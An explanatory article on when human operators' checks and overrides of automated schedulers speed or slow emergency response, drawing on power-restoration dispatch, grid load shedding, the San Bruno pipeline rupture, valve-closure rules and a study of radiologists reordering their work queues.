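# Human Oversight of Automated Scheduling in Critical Infrastructure: When Operator Intervention Speeds Emergency Response and When It Slows It

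## Automated task lists in emergencies and how operators change them

An automated scheduler is software that produces a task list, an ordered set of assignments for crews, vehicles or equipment. Clare's MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), lists air traffic control, railways, factories and satellite control among the fields that depend on real-time scheduling. Power companies use automated schedulers to send out crews after storms.

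In many of these settings, a human operator works alongside the scheduler. An intervention is any change the operator makes to the task list or the scheduler's settings. An override is an intervention that replaces the scheduler's choice with the operator's own. Interventions can bring help sooner, because operators often have information that the software lacks. They can also delay help, because operators take time to check a list and sometimes make it worse.

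### What a scheduler takes in and how it builds the list

Power restoration is a good example because several research groups have written out the whole calculation. The scheduler needs the tasks (damaged lines), the resources (crews), the travel times between sites and the repair times. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) adds the travel and repair times in sequence. A crew that reaches a damaged component at hour 1 and works on it for 3.5 hours finishes at hour 4.5, then drives to the next site, so its arrival time there is 4.5 hours plus the driving time.

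Constraints rule out lists that would not work. Most local electricity networks branch outward from a substation, so a repaired line carries no power until crews have also repaired every damaged line between it and the substation. Other constraints concern the voltage, the load on each line and the number of crews.

The scheduler compares task lists by scoring each one with a formula called the objective function. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks*, define the harm of an outage as the sum of w × T over all points on the network, where T is the time until a point has power again and w is a weight for its importance. A point that supplies a major hospital gets a larger weight than one that supplies houses with a similar load. The utility has to choose these weights, which Tan and colleagues take as given. Dehghani and colleagues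 use a formula that rewards restored load and subtracts a penalty for distance.

With one crew and jobs that do not depend on each other, Smith's ratio rule gives the list with the least weighted waiting. It divides each job's weight by its duration and puts the job with the highest ratio first. On a branching network the ratio must also account for the damaged lines farther out, as it does in a version by Tan and colleagues. With several crews, no known method finds the best list quickly in every case (the problem is "strongly NP-hard"), so schedulers accept good lists that may not be the best. One method starts with the best list for a single crew and gives the next job to whichever crew is free. Tan and colleagues proved that with m crews this method causes at most 2 − 1/m times the smallest possible harm, or 1.5 times with two crews.

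Eversource Energy, a New England utility, uses a scheduler for an earlier stage of the work, damage assessment, in which a crew visits a site to find out what has broken and what the repair will need. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (Shah, Tajmajer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The software reads the open damage reports, or tickets, from the company's outage management system, along with each available crew's last confirmed position. It scores every pairing of crew and ticket as the ticket's priority minus the driving distance. Priority depends first on whether the ticket involves a critical site or priority customer, then on the number of customers affected, then on the ticket's age. The software selects the set of pairings with the highest total score, treats each crew as if it had moved to its new site,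 and repeats the step until the crews have up to three tasks each. An earlier paper, *Optimized Rolling Allocation of Outages for Damage Assesment* (Shah, Tajmajer and Ntakou, 2025), reports that Eversource has used the system in several states during live storms.

### Why the list keeps changing

New damage appears while crews are working on the old, and field reports correct the first guesses about the damage. Dehghani and colleagues treat the time and place of failures as random. Their method plans a route through all the waiting failures, has the crew complete only part of it, and then plans a new route.

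Eversource's scheduler recalculates the whole schedule at regular intervals or whenever an operator asks. Only the first task on each crew's list is fixed, which spares crews from turning around on the road. Later tasks may change. Shah and colleagues compared lists of different lengths in one work area and chose three tasks, which took 45 seconds to compute. One-task lists took 25 seconds but needed frequent reruns, while five-task lists took 120 seconds and were more likely to become outdated.

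Suppose a falling tree brings down a line in a winter storm. Customers call, devices on the network send signals, and the outage management system opens a ticket. An operator can correct the ticket, or open one for damage that no customer has reported. The scheduler then puts the ticket on an assessment crew's list, and the operator can change the list before the crew gets it. Once the crew reports what it found, the job joins the queue for repair crews, and an operator can change the order of that queue. After the repair, the control room reconnects the customers, but an operator can still hold back one section if reconnecting it would strain the network. The action is complete only when the houses have power.

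The time available runs from the first sign of trouble until action can no longer prevent the harm. Silwal, Marasini and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders*, calculate it for a typical electrically heated house, where the indoor temperature falls from 21 °C to 10 °C in 6.2 hours when it is −20 °C outdoors. Assessment, driving, repair and any human check have to fit into those hours.

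### What an operator can change

One reason to keep an operator is that schedulers are brittle, meaning that they fail when something matters that their designers did not represent. Clare traces this to the design stage, since the software can take into account only the variables, goals and constraints that its designers thought critical and could put into numbers. Eversource's scheduler, for example, has no live GPS positions for crews, and if a driver radios in that a road is flooded, only the operator hears it. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes a similar gap in public transport, where staff log much of the real-time information on paper or pass it on by radio. The system it presents lets them enter such changes by hand, and each entry triggers a new calculation.

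From lightest to heaviest, an operator can do the following:

1. Approve the list. This changes nothing in it, but a crew's departure may depend on it.
2. Reorder the tasks. The crew does the same jobs in a different sequence.
3. Add or delete a task. An operator might remove a duplicate report, or add a fault that a field crew has just described. The scheduler then has to plan the rest again.
4. Reassign a resource. At Eversource an operator can lock a particular crew to a particular ticket, or freeze a crew so that the software leaves it out of the next plan.
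5. Change the objective function's weights. This can rearrange every crew's list at once. In *Learning Optimal Crew Dispatch for Grid Restoration Following an Earthquake* (2025), a single number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between finishing all repairs early and keeping down the total energy that customers go without. Shah and colleagues advise reviewing such settings at the start of a storm and then leaving them alone until it is over.
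6. Switch the scheduler off and dispatch by hand. Before Eversource had its scheduler, an operator scanned the queue, picked a crew, gave it one assignment and waited for the next update. Under a heavy flow of tickets, decisions made minutes apart could conflict or send crews back through territory they had already covered.

European law will soon require some of these powers. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them, where proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches first responders as high-risk, including some tools that leave the final decision to a human call-taker. The rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing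 industry federation.

How closely the operator follows each decision is a separate choice. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), Kandikatla and Radeljić define a human "in the loop" as a person who takes an active part in the system's decisions as they happen. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In scheduling, in-the-loop oversight is typically approval mode (the action waits until the operator says yes), and on-the-loop oversight is often veto mode (the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it within a set time). Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, but they concede that human review can delay urgent decisions. In an emergency, the riskiest decision may well be the most urgent, so the level of risk alone cannot determine which arrangement to use. Staffing also matters, because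 an operator with high utilization, meaning a large share of time spent busy with tasks, has little time left to examine a list.

### Two jobs and one crew

An invented example shows both the harm and the benefit that an operator's edit can bring. One repair crew has two jobs. Job A takes 1 hour and restores 3,000 customers. Job B takes 2 hours and restores 400 customers and a hospital. Travel time is zero, and the scheduler counts customer-hours without power but gives the hospital no extra weight.

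| Order | Job A's customers wait | Job B's customers and the hospital wait | Customer-hours without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3,000 × 1 + 400 × 3 = 4,200 |
| B, then A | 3 hours | 2 hours | 400 × 2 + 3,000 × 3 = 9,800 |

Smith's rule gives the same answer as the table. Job A restores 3,000 customers per hour of work and job B only 200, so the scheduler puts A first.

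Now the operator hears that the hospital's backup generator has failed, and moves B to the top of the list. This restores the hospital's power one hour sooner but adds 5,600 customer-hours of outage. By the scheduler's formula, which gives the hospital no extra weight, the change is a large mistake. It may still be the right decision, but only if one hour without power at the hospital is worse than 5,600 customer-hours elsewhere, which the operator must judge. If the objective function weighted the hospital as more than 5,600 customers, the scheduler would choose the same order without an override.

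Utilities' own rules tend to favor the operator's choice. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018) places hospitals and other essential services ahead of the repairs that reconnect the most customers. FirstEnergy's *Service Restoration Process*, a chart from an American utility, does the same but notes that the order may change with conditions. For example, if the hospital's generator is running well and has plenty of fuel, the extra hour would do the hospital little harm, and the list that puts A first would be better.

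The example also separates two errors of judgment. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. An operator shows it by approving "A, then B" without reading the log message about the failed generator. *Article 14* requires providers to help operators stay aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it.

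Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. If an operator knows the generator is running and accepts the scheduler's goal, but moves B up out of distrust for the software, the change loses 5,600 customer-hours for almost no benefit. Clare notes that operators with low trust in a scheduler may spend too much time adjusting its plans, and that excessive trust in automation has contributed to deadly accidents. Clare also treats a mismatch of goals as a separate problem from trust. An operator who overrides the list because the formula leaves out the hospital is not showing algorithm aversion, so a count of overrides is not enough to tell which of these problems a control room has.

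### What counts as an improvement

An operator's intervention improves the response if it avoids harm or brings effective action sooner. A fast decision matters only if it contributes to one of these results. For example, approving a task list in five seconds doesn't help if the crew then drives to a blocked road.

Planners still have to choose which harm to count, in realistic models as in the invented example. Silwal and colleagues simulated a rural power line that serves 680 houses in a town, a distant village and the farms around them. With two crews, total outage time was lowest when both waited in town before the storm. Moving one to the village raised the expected outage time by 5.3 percent, from 798 to 840 house-hours, but cut the hours that houses spent without power past the 6.2-hour cooling deadline by 39 percent, from 96 to 59. At −20 °C, the move was the better choice if the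 extra weight given to an hour past the deadline exceeded about 1.1 times the weight of an ordinary outage hour. At −18 °C, the threshold was 2.3 times. A third crew removed the conflict, since two crews could wait in town and one in the village. The model assumes identical houses and six damage scenarios, so its percentages will not apply to a real network, though the two measures may well conflict there too.

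The same simulation shows that completing a repair does not always restore power to everyone immediately. When the village's line failed, the nearer crew repaired it after 5.8 hours. But cold houses draw extra power while they warm up, and reconnecting the village and the farms beyond it together would have pushed the voltage below its permitted minimum, so the farms had to wait until 11.3 hours. An operator who hurried the repair without accounting for this limit would not have reconnected the farms any sooner.

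Measures taken early in the response can also mislead. Shah and colleagues replayed a storm of March 7, 2025, with 27 crews and 272 tickets. The scheduler's routes totaled 1,229 miles, compared with 1,930 in the historical record, and the crews' first three tasks covered damage affecting 631 customers instead of 446. A rule that gave more weight to customer numbers reached 759 customers but added 51 miles. They caution that early assessment alone does not prove shorter outages, because the replay leaves out repair crews and switching. The simulated crews also did not face the access delays and safety holds that slowed the real ones, which can exaggerate the saving in miles. Because the simulated crews followed every recommendation, the replay tests only the scheduler, not whether operators' edits would have helped.

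## Whether a human check fits the time available and repays its delay

In the winter-storm model by Silwal and colleagues, a house without power at −20 °C had 6.2 hours before it got too cold. Suppose a utility needs 1 hour to assess the damage, 1 hour to drive there and 3.5 hours to make the repair. That leaves 42 minutes for everything else, including an operator's check of the task list. A five-minute check fits easily, but with an hour-long check the house gets too cold even if the operator finds nothing to change.

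A human check must fit into the time available, and it must also prevent more delay than it causes, because an operator who checks every list delays the correct ones too.

### Comparing the time needed with the time available

A response prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time available

Detecting means noticing the first sign of trouble, diagnosing means working out what has happened, and deciding means choosing a response. In approval mode, deciding includes the wait for the operator to approve. Acting lasts until the harm stops, so it includes a crew's drive to the site or the time a valve takes to close.

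All of these times vary. If a process leaves 5 minutes for a check, an operator who usually needs 2 minutes will still be too late if one check in twenty takes 10. A designer should compare the time available with a slow response, not an average one.

Some processes move too fast for a person to intervene. In a power grid, generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, 60 Hz in North America. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole grid can collapse. Automatic load shedding stops the frequency from falling further by cutting off power to blocks of customers.

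Some grid emergencies require a response before anyone could read an alarm. If a 60 Hz grid suddenly lacks 25 percent of the power it needs, and its spinning machines hold as much energy as the grid consumes in 4 seconds, its frequency at first falls by roughly 0.25 × 60 / (2 × 4), or about 1.9 Hz, per second. At that rate, it passes 59.3 Hz in less than 0.4 seconds.

NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, therefore requires utilities to disconnect load automatically. Planners must design for a shortfall of up to 25 percent. In their simulations, the frequency must stay above a limit curve for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Human judgment comes before and after the event. Planners test the design by simulation at least every five years, and if part of the grid breaks away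 and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the program, they have a year to assess how well it worked. Waiting for an operator's approval would defeat the purpose of load shedding, although load shedding cannot stop every collapse, as the Iberian blackout of 2025 showed.

An earthquake warning may give a train less than half a minute to brake. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave at roughly 6 kilometers per second and a slower, more destructive one at about 3.5. The destructive wave takes about 29 seconds to travel 100 kilometers, so if sensors near the source raise the alarm after 5 seconds, a train at that distance has 24 seconds to brake. If the train is traveling at 300 km/h and loses 3 km/h every second, it will have slowed to 228 km/h when the shaking starts. If the driver first spends 10 seconds confirming the warning, the train will still be going 258 km/h, with 28 percent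 more kinetic energy than if it had braked immediately.

Japan's high-speed lines and the BART network around San Francisco therefore start braking trains automatically. A false alarm usually delays passengers by only a few minutes, which is another reason to leave out the human check. A driver or controller can still decide when it is safe to speed up again, since that decision has no such deadline.

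At nuclear plants the time available can run from minutes to hours, and regulators ask for proof that people can act within it. When a U.S. plant's safety analysis relies on a manual action, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares two figures. The time available comes from an analysis of how the accident would develop. The time required comes from evidence such as timed trials with real crews. Analysts can express the margin as a percentage:

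time margin = (time available − time required) / time required × 100

An action that needs 20 minutes and has 50 minutes available has a margin of 30 minutes, or 150 percent of the time needed. That margin has to cover what a trial leaves out, such as a slower crew or smoke in a corridor. The NRC's Standard Review Plan calls for a closer look when the margin is limited, such as less than 30 minutes. In German practice, automatic systems generally have to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident that the plant was designed for, without relying on an operator.

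### San Bruno: 95 minutes to close two valves

A ruptured gas pipeline does some of its harm within seconds, but the fire lasts as long as gas keeps flowing. An operator therefore often has time to do something useful, though every minute of hesitation adds to the harm.

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. Gas was reaching the break from both the north and the south, so someone had to close a valve on each side. The two nearest valves were about 1.5 miles apart, and both worked only by hand.

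The sequence below combines times from two documents. *Safety Recommendation* (2011) is a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident. *Pipeline Safety* (2022) is a rule from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the U.S. pipeline regulator.

| Time (p.m.) | Minutes after the rupture | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6:11 | 0 | The pipeline ruptured. The first emergency call came within a minute. |
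| 6:18 | 7 | One control-room operator knew by now that this pipeline, Line 132, had broken, as the operator later told investigators. |
| 6:35 | 24 | Two mechanics reported to a company yard on their own initiative. |
| 6:55 | 44 | Another control-room operator and a superintendent at the scene still believed that a smaller local distribution line had broken. |
| 7:06 | 55 | The mechanics decided to leave for the valves. |
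| 7:20 | 69 | They reached the first valve. |
| 7:25 | 74 | PG&E staff confirmed that a large transmission line had failed. |
| 7:29 | 78 | The control room closed remote valves at a nearby station. |
| 7:30 | 79 | The mechanics closed the south valve. |
| 7:46 | 95 | They closed the north valve, which isolated the break. |

Of the 95 minutes, 55 passed before anyone set out for the valves, and the drive and the work by hand took the other 40. If the mechanics had left as soon as they reported to the yard and worked at the same pace, they would have isolated the break at 7:15, after 64 minutes. They would have needed permission to go, but they would not have needed to know for certain which line had broken, because they could have turned back.

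The NTSB judged the 95 minutes excessive. PG&E's manager of gas system operations acknowledged at a hearing that remote-control valves could have saved about an hour. Automatic valves, which close when their sensors detect a sharp fall in pressure, might have saved more. At a station near the break, the pressure dropped from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes, more than enough to trigger such a valve on the downstream side. The valve's closing would also have shown control room operators where the break was.

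Equipment was only part of the problem, because the control room could have closed the station's remote valves all along but did not until a supervisor with the mechanics asked. The control system also lacked closely spaced pressure sensors and a model that could recognize a line break, so its operators had little evidence to settle their disagreement. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require better detection tools and also require automatic or remote-control valves in densely populated and other high-consequence areas.

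It is less certain how much harm a faster shutdown prevents. GAO's *Pipeline Safety*, a 2013 report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, found that most deaths and damage occur in the first few minutes after a rupture. Its industry sources expected automated valves to prevent deaths and injuries only where people cannot leave quickly, as in hospitals and prisons. In one rupture, automatic valves closed within a minute, but the explosion still killed one worker and injured seven others. The gas left in the 20-mile section between the valves fed the fire for several hours.

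A 2006 PG&E memorandum had similarly concluded that such valves would have "little or no effect" on safety or property. San Bruno is evidence against the claim about property. The investigators found that the long fire would have spread to more houses, weakened buildings that could have sheltered residents, and kept firefighters out of the area. The time available was effectively zero for people in the initial blast but longer for houses farther down the street, some of which an earlier shutdown could have saved.

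### The 30-minute rule and when its clock starts

The NTSB asked for standards on rapid shutdown as early as 1971 and for faster action on automatic or remote valves in 1995. The San Bruno valve recommendation was still open in October 2020, when Hall (2020) testified for the NTSB before a California Senate committee.

The 2022 federal rule applies to most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter. "Entirely replaced" means that at least 2 miles of pipe within a 5-mile stretch were replaced over 24 months. Owners must install automatic or remote-control valves, or an equivalent, and close them as soon as practicable after identifying a rupture, within 30 minutes at most. A federal court later struck down the part of the rule on gathering lines, which collect gas or oil from wells, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2024) wrote the court's decision into the regulations.

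The 30 minutes start when the operator identifies the rupture, not when the pipe breaks. PHMSA had first proposed 10 minutes to identify a rupture and another 40 to close the valves. Industry representatives objected mainly to the 10 minutes, because terrain and operating conditions differ too much between systems. Two advisory committees, drawn from government, industry and the public, then unanimously supported a shorter closing time of 30 minutes on condition that PHMSA drop the identification limit. PHMSA agreed, and kept a requirement for written procedures on identifying ruptures but set no time limit for it.

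Whether the San Bruno shutdown would have met the 30-minute limit depends on when identification occurred. Counted from 6:18, when one operator knew that Line 132 had broken, the shutdown took 88 minutes, nearly three times the limit. Counted from 7:25, when the company confirmed the failure, it took 21 minutes and would have met the limit. If the limit runs from confirmation, a company can therefore spend an hour on diagnosis and still comply, while the fire burns for an hour and a half. A designer setting a limit on human review would be safer starting the count at the first alarm, which the software can record without anyone's judgment.

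Companies also disputed whether the closing time was long enough. Northern Natural Gas wanted a total of 60 minutes to identify a rupture and close the valves. It argued that 40 minutes was too short for a controller to evaluate a pressure change and would cause hasty shutdowns, which could leave homes in its region without heat. Industry groups pointed out that the response had taken more than 40 minutes in almost 60 percent of reportable ruptures from 2010 to 2019. That figure is a poor guide to what remote valves can achieve, since many lines had manual ones. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) examined gas pipeline incidents in populated or high-consequence areas, and in about 83 percent of them crews used manual valves on both sides of the break.

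The same report gives the best available comparison of closing times on gas pipelines, though from a very small sample. In 21 incidents with manual valves, closing took an average of 4 hours and 43 minutes after identification. In two incidents with automatic or remote valves, it took 17 and 50 minutes. These valves closed faster, as expected, but two cases are too few for a reliable average, and crews may have had less reason to hurry in some of the 21 manual-valve incidents. One of the two automatic or remote closures would still have missed a 30-minute limit.

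A person also decides when to close a remote-control valve. In July 2011 an oil pipeline failed near Laurel, Montana, and controllers shut down the pumps and the valves at the start of the line within 10 minutes of the alarms. A remote-control valve just upstream of the Yellowstone River stayed open for another 46 minutes while staff analyzed alarms and data. About 1,510 barrels of oil entered the river, and the regulator found that the delay had made the spill worse.

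San Bruno's pipeline dated from the 1950s, so the 2022 rule would have required new valves on it only if PG&E had replaced a long enough stretch. The National Academies studied whether to extend the requirement to existing lines. *Assessing the Need for New Regulatory Standards*, which announced the results, says a broad requirement is "not currently advisable" because the cost, feasibility and benefit vary so much from site to site.

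### What happens when a valve closes by mistake

A faster shutdown helps only when something has broken. One pipeline company told GAO about an accidental closure in New Jersey that cut deliveries to customers in New York City during high winter demand. Loss of supply, including heat, is the main danger of such a closure on a gas line. On an oil line, pressure can also build up behind the closed valve and rupture the pipe. For this reason, the oil companies GAO interviewed generally did not install automatic shutoff valves, though they did use remote-control ones.

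Some gas companies warned that an automatic valve made less sensitive, so that it ignores ordinary pressure changes, might also fail to close in a real emergency. Seven of the eight companies GAO interviewed decided valve by valve whether to use automatic valves, but the eighth had chosen them for its whole system so that control-room staff would not have to judge whether to close a valve. It believed that its process for adapting to changes in pressure and flow had nearly eliminated accidental closures.

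The NTSB described newer valves that offer a compromise. They track a line's normal pressure changes to avoid false triggers, and they alert the control room when they are about to close so that an operator can stop them. This form of veto mode keeps a human check for false alarms.

Closing a valve can do harm even when the rupture is real. Members of the gas advisory committee raised the case of a pipeline that is the only supply for a hospital or a power plant. PHMSA allows a gas company to plan to leave a valve on such a pipeline open beyond 30 minutes, but the company must apply beforehand, show that closing it would endanger the public, and agree on the plan with local emergency responders. People still make the decision, but they have weeks to consider it. PHMSA refused to let companies and responders settle the question for the first time during the emergency, because the discussion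 could delay the shutdown and the responders would probably lack the information to decide quickly.

### Whether the check repays its delay

Suppose there is enough time for a check. Whether to have one then depends on how often the scheduler is wrong and what the operator does about it. For each proposal that the scheduler makes, the average gain from a check is

net minutes gained = e·c·G − (1 − e)·f·H − t

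Here e is the chance that the proposal is wrong, c is the chance that the operator then corrects it, and G is the number of minutes the correction saves. If the proposal is right, f is the chance that the operator spoils it, and H is the number of minutes lost as a result. The review takes t minutes, including any wait for a busy operator, whether or not the operator changes the proposal.

In an invented example, the operator corrects 60 percent of wrong proposals (c = 0.6), and each correction saves 30 minutes (G = 30). The operator also spoils 5 percent of right proposals (f = 0.05), and each spoiled proposal loses 10 minutes (H = 10). Each review takes 1 minute (t = 1).

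If 10 out of 100 proposals are wrong, the operator corrects 6 of them, which saves 180 minutes. The operator also spoils an average of 4.5 of the 90 right ones, which loses 45 minutes. Reviewing all 100 proposals takes 100 minutes. The check therefore saves a net 35 minutes, or 0.35 minutes per proposal.

| Share of proposals that are wrong (e) | Minutes saved by corrections | Minutes lost by spoiling right proposals | Minutes of review | Net minutes gained |
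|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 8% | 1.44 | 0.46 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.00 | −0.575 |

With a 5 percent error rate, the same operator, working just as carefully, makes the response slower. The check breaks even when

e = (t + f·H) / (c·G + f·H)

which here is 1.5 / 18.5, or about 8 percent. A check that was worth having can therefore stop being worthwhile when the company improves its software.

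The operator's performance affects the threshold as much as the scheduler's does. If automation bias reduces the share of errors that the operator corrects from 60 to 30 percent, the check breaks even only when about 16 percent of proposals are wrong. Adding 1.5 minutes of waiting to each review has almost the same effect. Algorithm aversion raises f, the share of right proposals that the operator spoils. If f rises from 5 to 15 percent, the threshold rises to about 13 percent.

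The pipeline investigations record in detail how long the human steps took, but they do not provide values for e, c or f. A control room would have to estimate these from its own records. The formula also makes three assumptions that can be wrong: that every minute of delay does the same harm, that an average fairly summarizes many cases, and that nothing happens until the review ends.

### When harm rises steeply with delay

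Suppose that a right proposal brings help in 10 minutes and a wrong one in 40, that 5 percent of proposals are wrong, and that the other values stay the same. Suppose also that help is useless after a certain deadline. The share of cases in which help arrives in time then depends on the deadline.

| Deadline | Help in time without a check | Help in time with a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 minutes | 95% | 0% |
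| 15 minutes | 95% | 93.25% |
| 25 minutes | 95% | 98% |

With a deadline of 10.5 minutes, one minute of review makes every response late, including those the scheduler got right. With a deadline of 15 minutes, the operator has time to correct errors, but a response takes 21 minutes if the operator wrongly changes a correct proposal. Review makes 3 percent of responses on time that would have been late, and 4.75 percent late that would have been on time. With a deadline of 25 minutes, even the responses the operator wrongly changes arrive in time, so review prevents some late responses and causes none. Review adds the same average number of minutes in all three rows.

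Harm can also rise steeply with delay when there is no single deadline. Suppose it grows with the square of the delay, so that a 40-minute delay does 16 times as much harm as a 10-minute one. A wrong proposal is then much worse than a slightly late one, so with the same invented values, the check reduces expected harm once the error rate exceeds about 4 percent, rather than 8.

A steep rise in harm therefore does not by itself favor speed or caution. Operators should skip the review if it would delay good responses past a point of no return. If there is still time to spare and the errors cause long delays, the case for a review is stronger than it appears from the average number of minutes.

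### When errors are rare but catastrophic

If only 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the other values are unchanged, a correction has to save almost 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, to make up for the check's delay. An ordinary mistake in the order of repairs will not add that much outage time. But switching power back on while a crew is touching the line could kill someone, and most people would accept far more than 42 hours of added outage to prevent a death.

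This is a reason to check dangerous actions, such as restoring power to a line under repair, rather than every item on the list. An average over all proposals hides the difference. Selective checking also makes sense when errors are simply more likely in some proposals than in others. Suppose again that 5 percent of proposals are wrong, but a warning flag marks one proposal in five, and 20 percent of the flagged ones are wrong. Reviewing everything loses 0.575 minutes per proposal. Reviewing only the flagged ones gains 2.2 minutes on each, or 0.44 minutes averaged over all proposals. This gain depends on how well the flag identifies likely errors, and an error that the designers never thought of may not trigger it.

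A human check can also cause a catastrophe. When an oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, controllers mistook the alarms for a side effect of a planned shutdown, and about 17 hours passed before they began to close the remote valves, according to the National Academies. In the formula, this is a correct proposal spoiled by the check, with a very large H. If staff dismissed 1 in 100 genuine alarms for that long, the average delay would be about 10 minutes per genuine alarm, ten times the delay from a one-minute review. A case for human checks that relies on rare disasters should also count those that happen because a person overrules a correct alarm.

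### When the review runs while the action is under way

Much of the conflict between speed and checking disappears if the first step is easy to undo. Suppose a repair crew starts driving at once while the operator takes a minute to review the assignment. If the operator changes it, the crew has driven for one minute in the wrong direction and needs another to come back. Nobody else waits. With u for the minutes lost by turning around, the formula becomes

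net minutes gained = e·c·(G − u) − (1 − e)·f·(H + u)

The review time t no longer appears in the formula because correct proposals don't wait for the review. With u = 2 and 5 percent of proposals wrong, the check now saves 0.27 minutes per proposal, while the same review before departure lost 0.575. It breaks even at an error rate of about 3.4 percent instead of 8. The advantage shrinks as turning around takes longer, for example when a crew has already begun to set up its equipment.

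The 2022 pipeline rule uses this approach for one step. Pipeline companies must call the local emergency center as soon as they have notice of a potential rupture, before confirming it. Fire engines can then be on their way while the control room studies its pressure readings. If the alarm is false, the fire service makes an unnecessary trip.

The part of the response that starts early must reduce the harm or shorten the later steps. At the Yellowstone River, the controllers stopped the pumps before they had finished their analysis, which reduced the flow, but the oil already in the pipe kept draining through the open valve by the river. The companies that GAO interviewed feared sudden closures mainly because pressure can build up while oil is still flowing, and that danger should have been smaller with the pumps off. Closing the valve first and analyzing the alarms afterward would probably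 have kept some of the oil out of the river, though the restart would have taken longer if the alarms had turned out to be false.

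## Which decisions operators should be allowed to override

Whether a human check is worth the delay depends on how often operators correct the scheduler's mistakes and how often they replace a good proposal with a worse one. Both rates vary with the kind of decision. An operator who has just talked to a driver is a good judge of whether a road is passable, but may be a poor judge of which of 40 similar repairs should come next. A control room can therefore allow overrides for some kinds of decisions and not for others.

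### What makes an override worth having

An override helps when it is based on relevant information that the scheduler lacks. Other overrides come from habit, convenience or chance variation in the operator's judgment. For example, an operator might put off a job because it is awkward, without having learned anything new about the emergency. If the scheduler's list is reasonably good, these overrides make it worse on average.

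Many overrides mix information with noise, and a short calculation shows how much information they need. Suppose the scheduler's data favor its own order by D minutes over the order that the operator prefers. The operator believes that something missing from the data is worth s minutes the other way. Part of s is real and the rest is noise. If the two parts are independent and each follows a bell curve centered on zero, the best estimate of the real part is r × s, where

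r = variance of the real part / (variance of the real part + variance of the noise)

The override saves time on average only if r × s is greater than D.

Let D be 10 minutes and s be 15 minutes. If s is taken at face value, the override saves 5 minutes. If r is 0.8, the missing fact is worth 12 minutes on average, and the override saves 2 minutes. If r is 0.5, the fact is worth 7.5 minutes, and the override loses 2.5 minutes. Even careful, well-meaning operators can lose time this way, because people override when their impression is strong, and noise has often inflated a strong impression. A hospital engineer's report that a generator has failed would have an r close to 1, while a hunch that a repair will go quickly would have a much lower r.

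Control room staff cannot measure r for a single override, but they can learn from workplaces where people changed computer-generated lists and instructions thousands or millions of times.

### Radiologists who reordered their queues

The largest of these studies, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists at a company that reads medical scans for other organizations. The company's system assigned cases to the doctors' queues at random, and the company expected doctors to read them in order of arrival. Instead, doctors often grouped similar scans together and moved scans that they expected to finish quickly to the front.

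An earlier version of the study, which covered about 2.7 million cases, found that doctors departed from the order more than 42 percent of the time, which added 13 percent to the time per case, according to Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*. The researchers estimated that keeping to the order would have saved the company 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profit by 3 percent, Health Imaging reported.

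Simply comparing reordered cases with the rest could mislead. If doctors tend to reorder when they are tired, for example, the reordered cases will look slow even if reordering does no harm. Ibanez and colleagues therefore used an instrumental-variable method, which relies on a factor that makes a choice more likely but affects the result only through that choice. In this study, the factor was chance variation in the queue. A doctor has more reason to skip ahead when a quick scan, or one similar to the last, happens to be farther down the list. Because the system assigned scans at random, this variation should not otherwise change how long a given scan takes to read.

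One equation estimates the chance that a doctor reads scans out of order, given the scans in the queue that might tempt them to. A second estimates reading time, adjusting for scan type, number of images, queue length and variety, and differences between doctors.

The percentages below follow from one version of the model in the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues, for a doctor with no earlier cases on record. They are relative to the next scan in line, when that scan is neither the quickest in the queue nor similar to the last one. The comparison adjusts for the type of scan, so "longer" means longer than that type normally takes.

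| Scan that the doctor read | Effect on reading time |
|---|---|
| Next in line, and similar to the last one by chance | 1.0% shorter |
| Next in line, and the quickest in the queue by chance | 1.6% longer |
| Out of order, similar to the last one | 5.4% longer |
| Out of order, neither similar nor the quickest | 8.3% longer |
| Out of order, the quickest in the queue | 14.1% longer |

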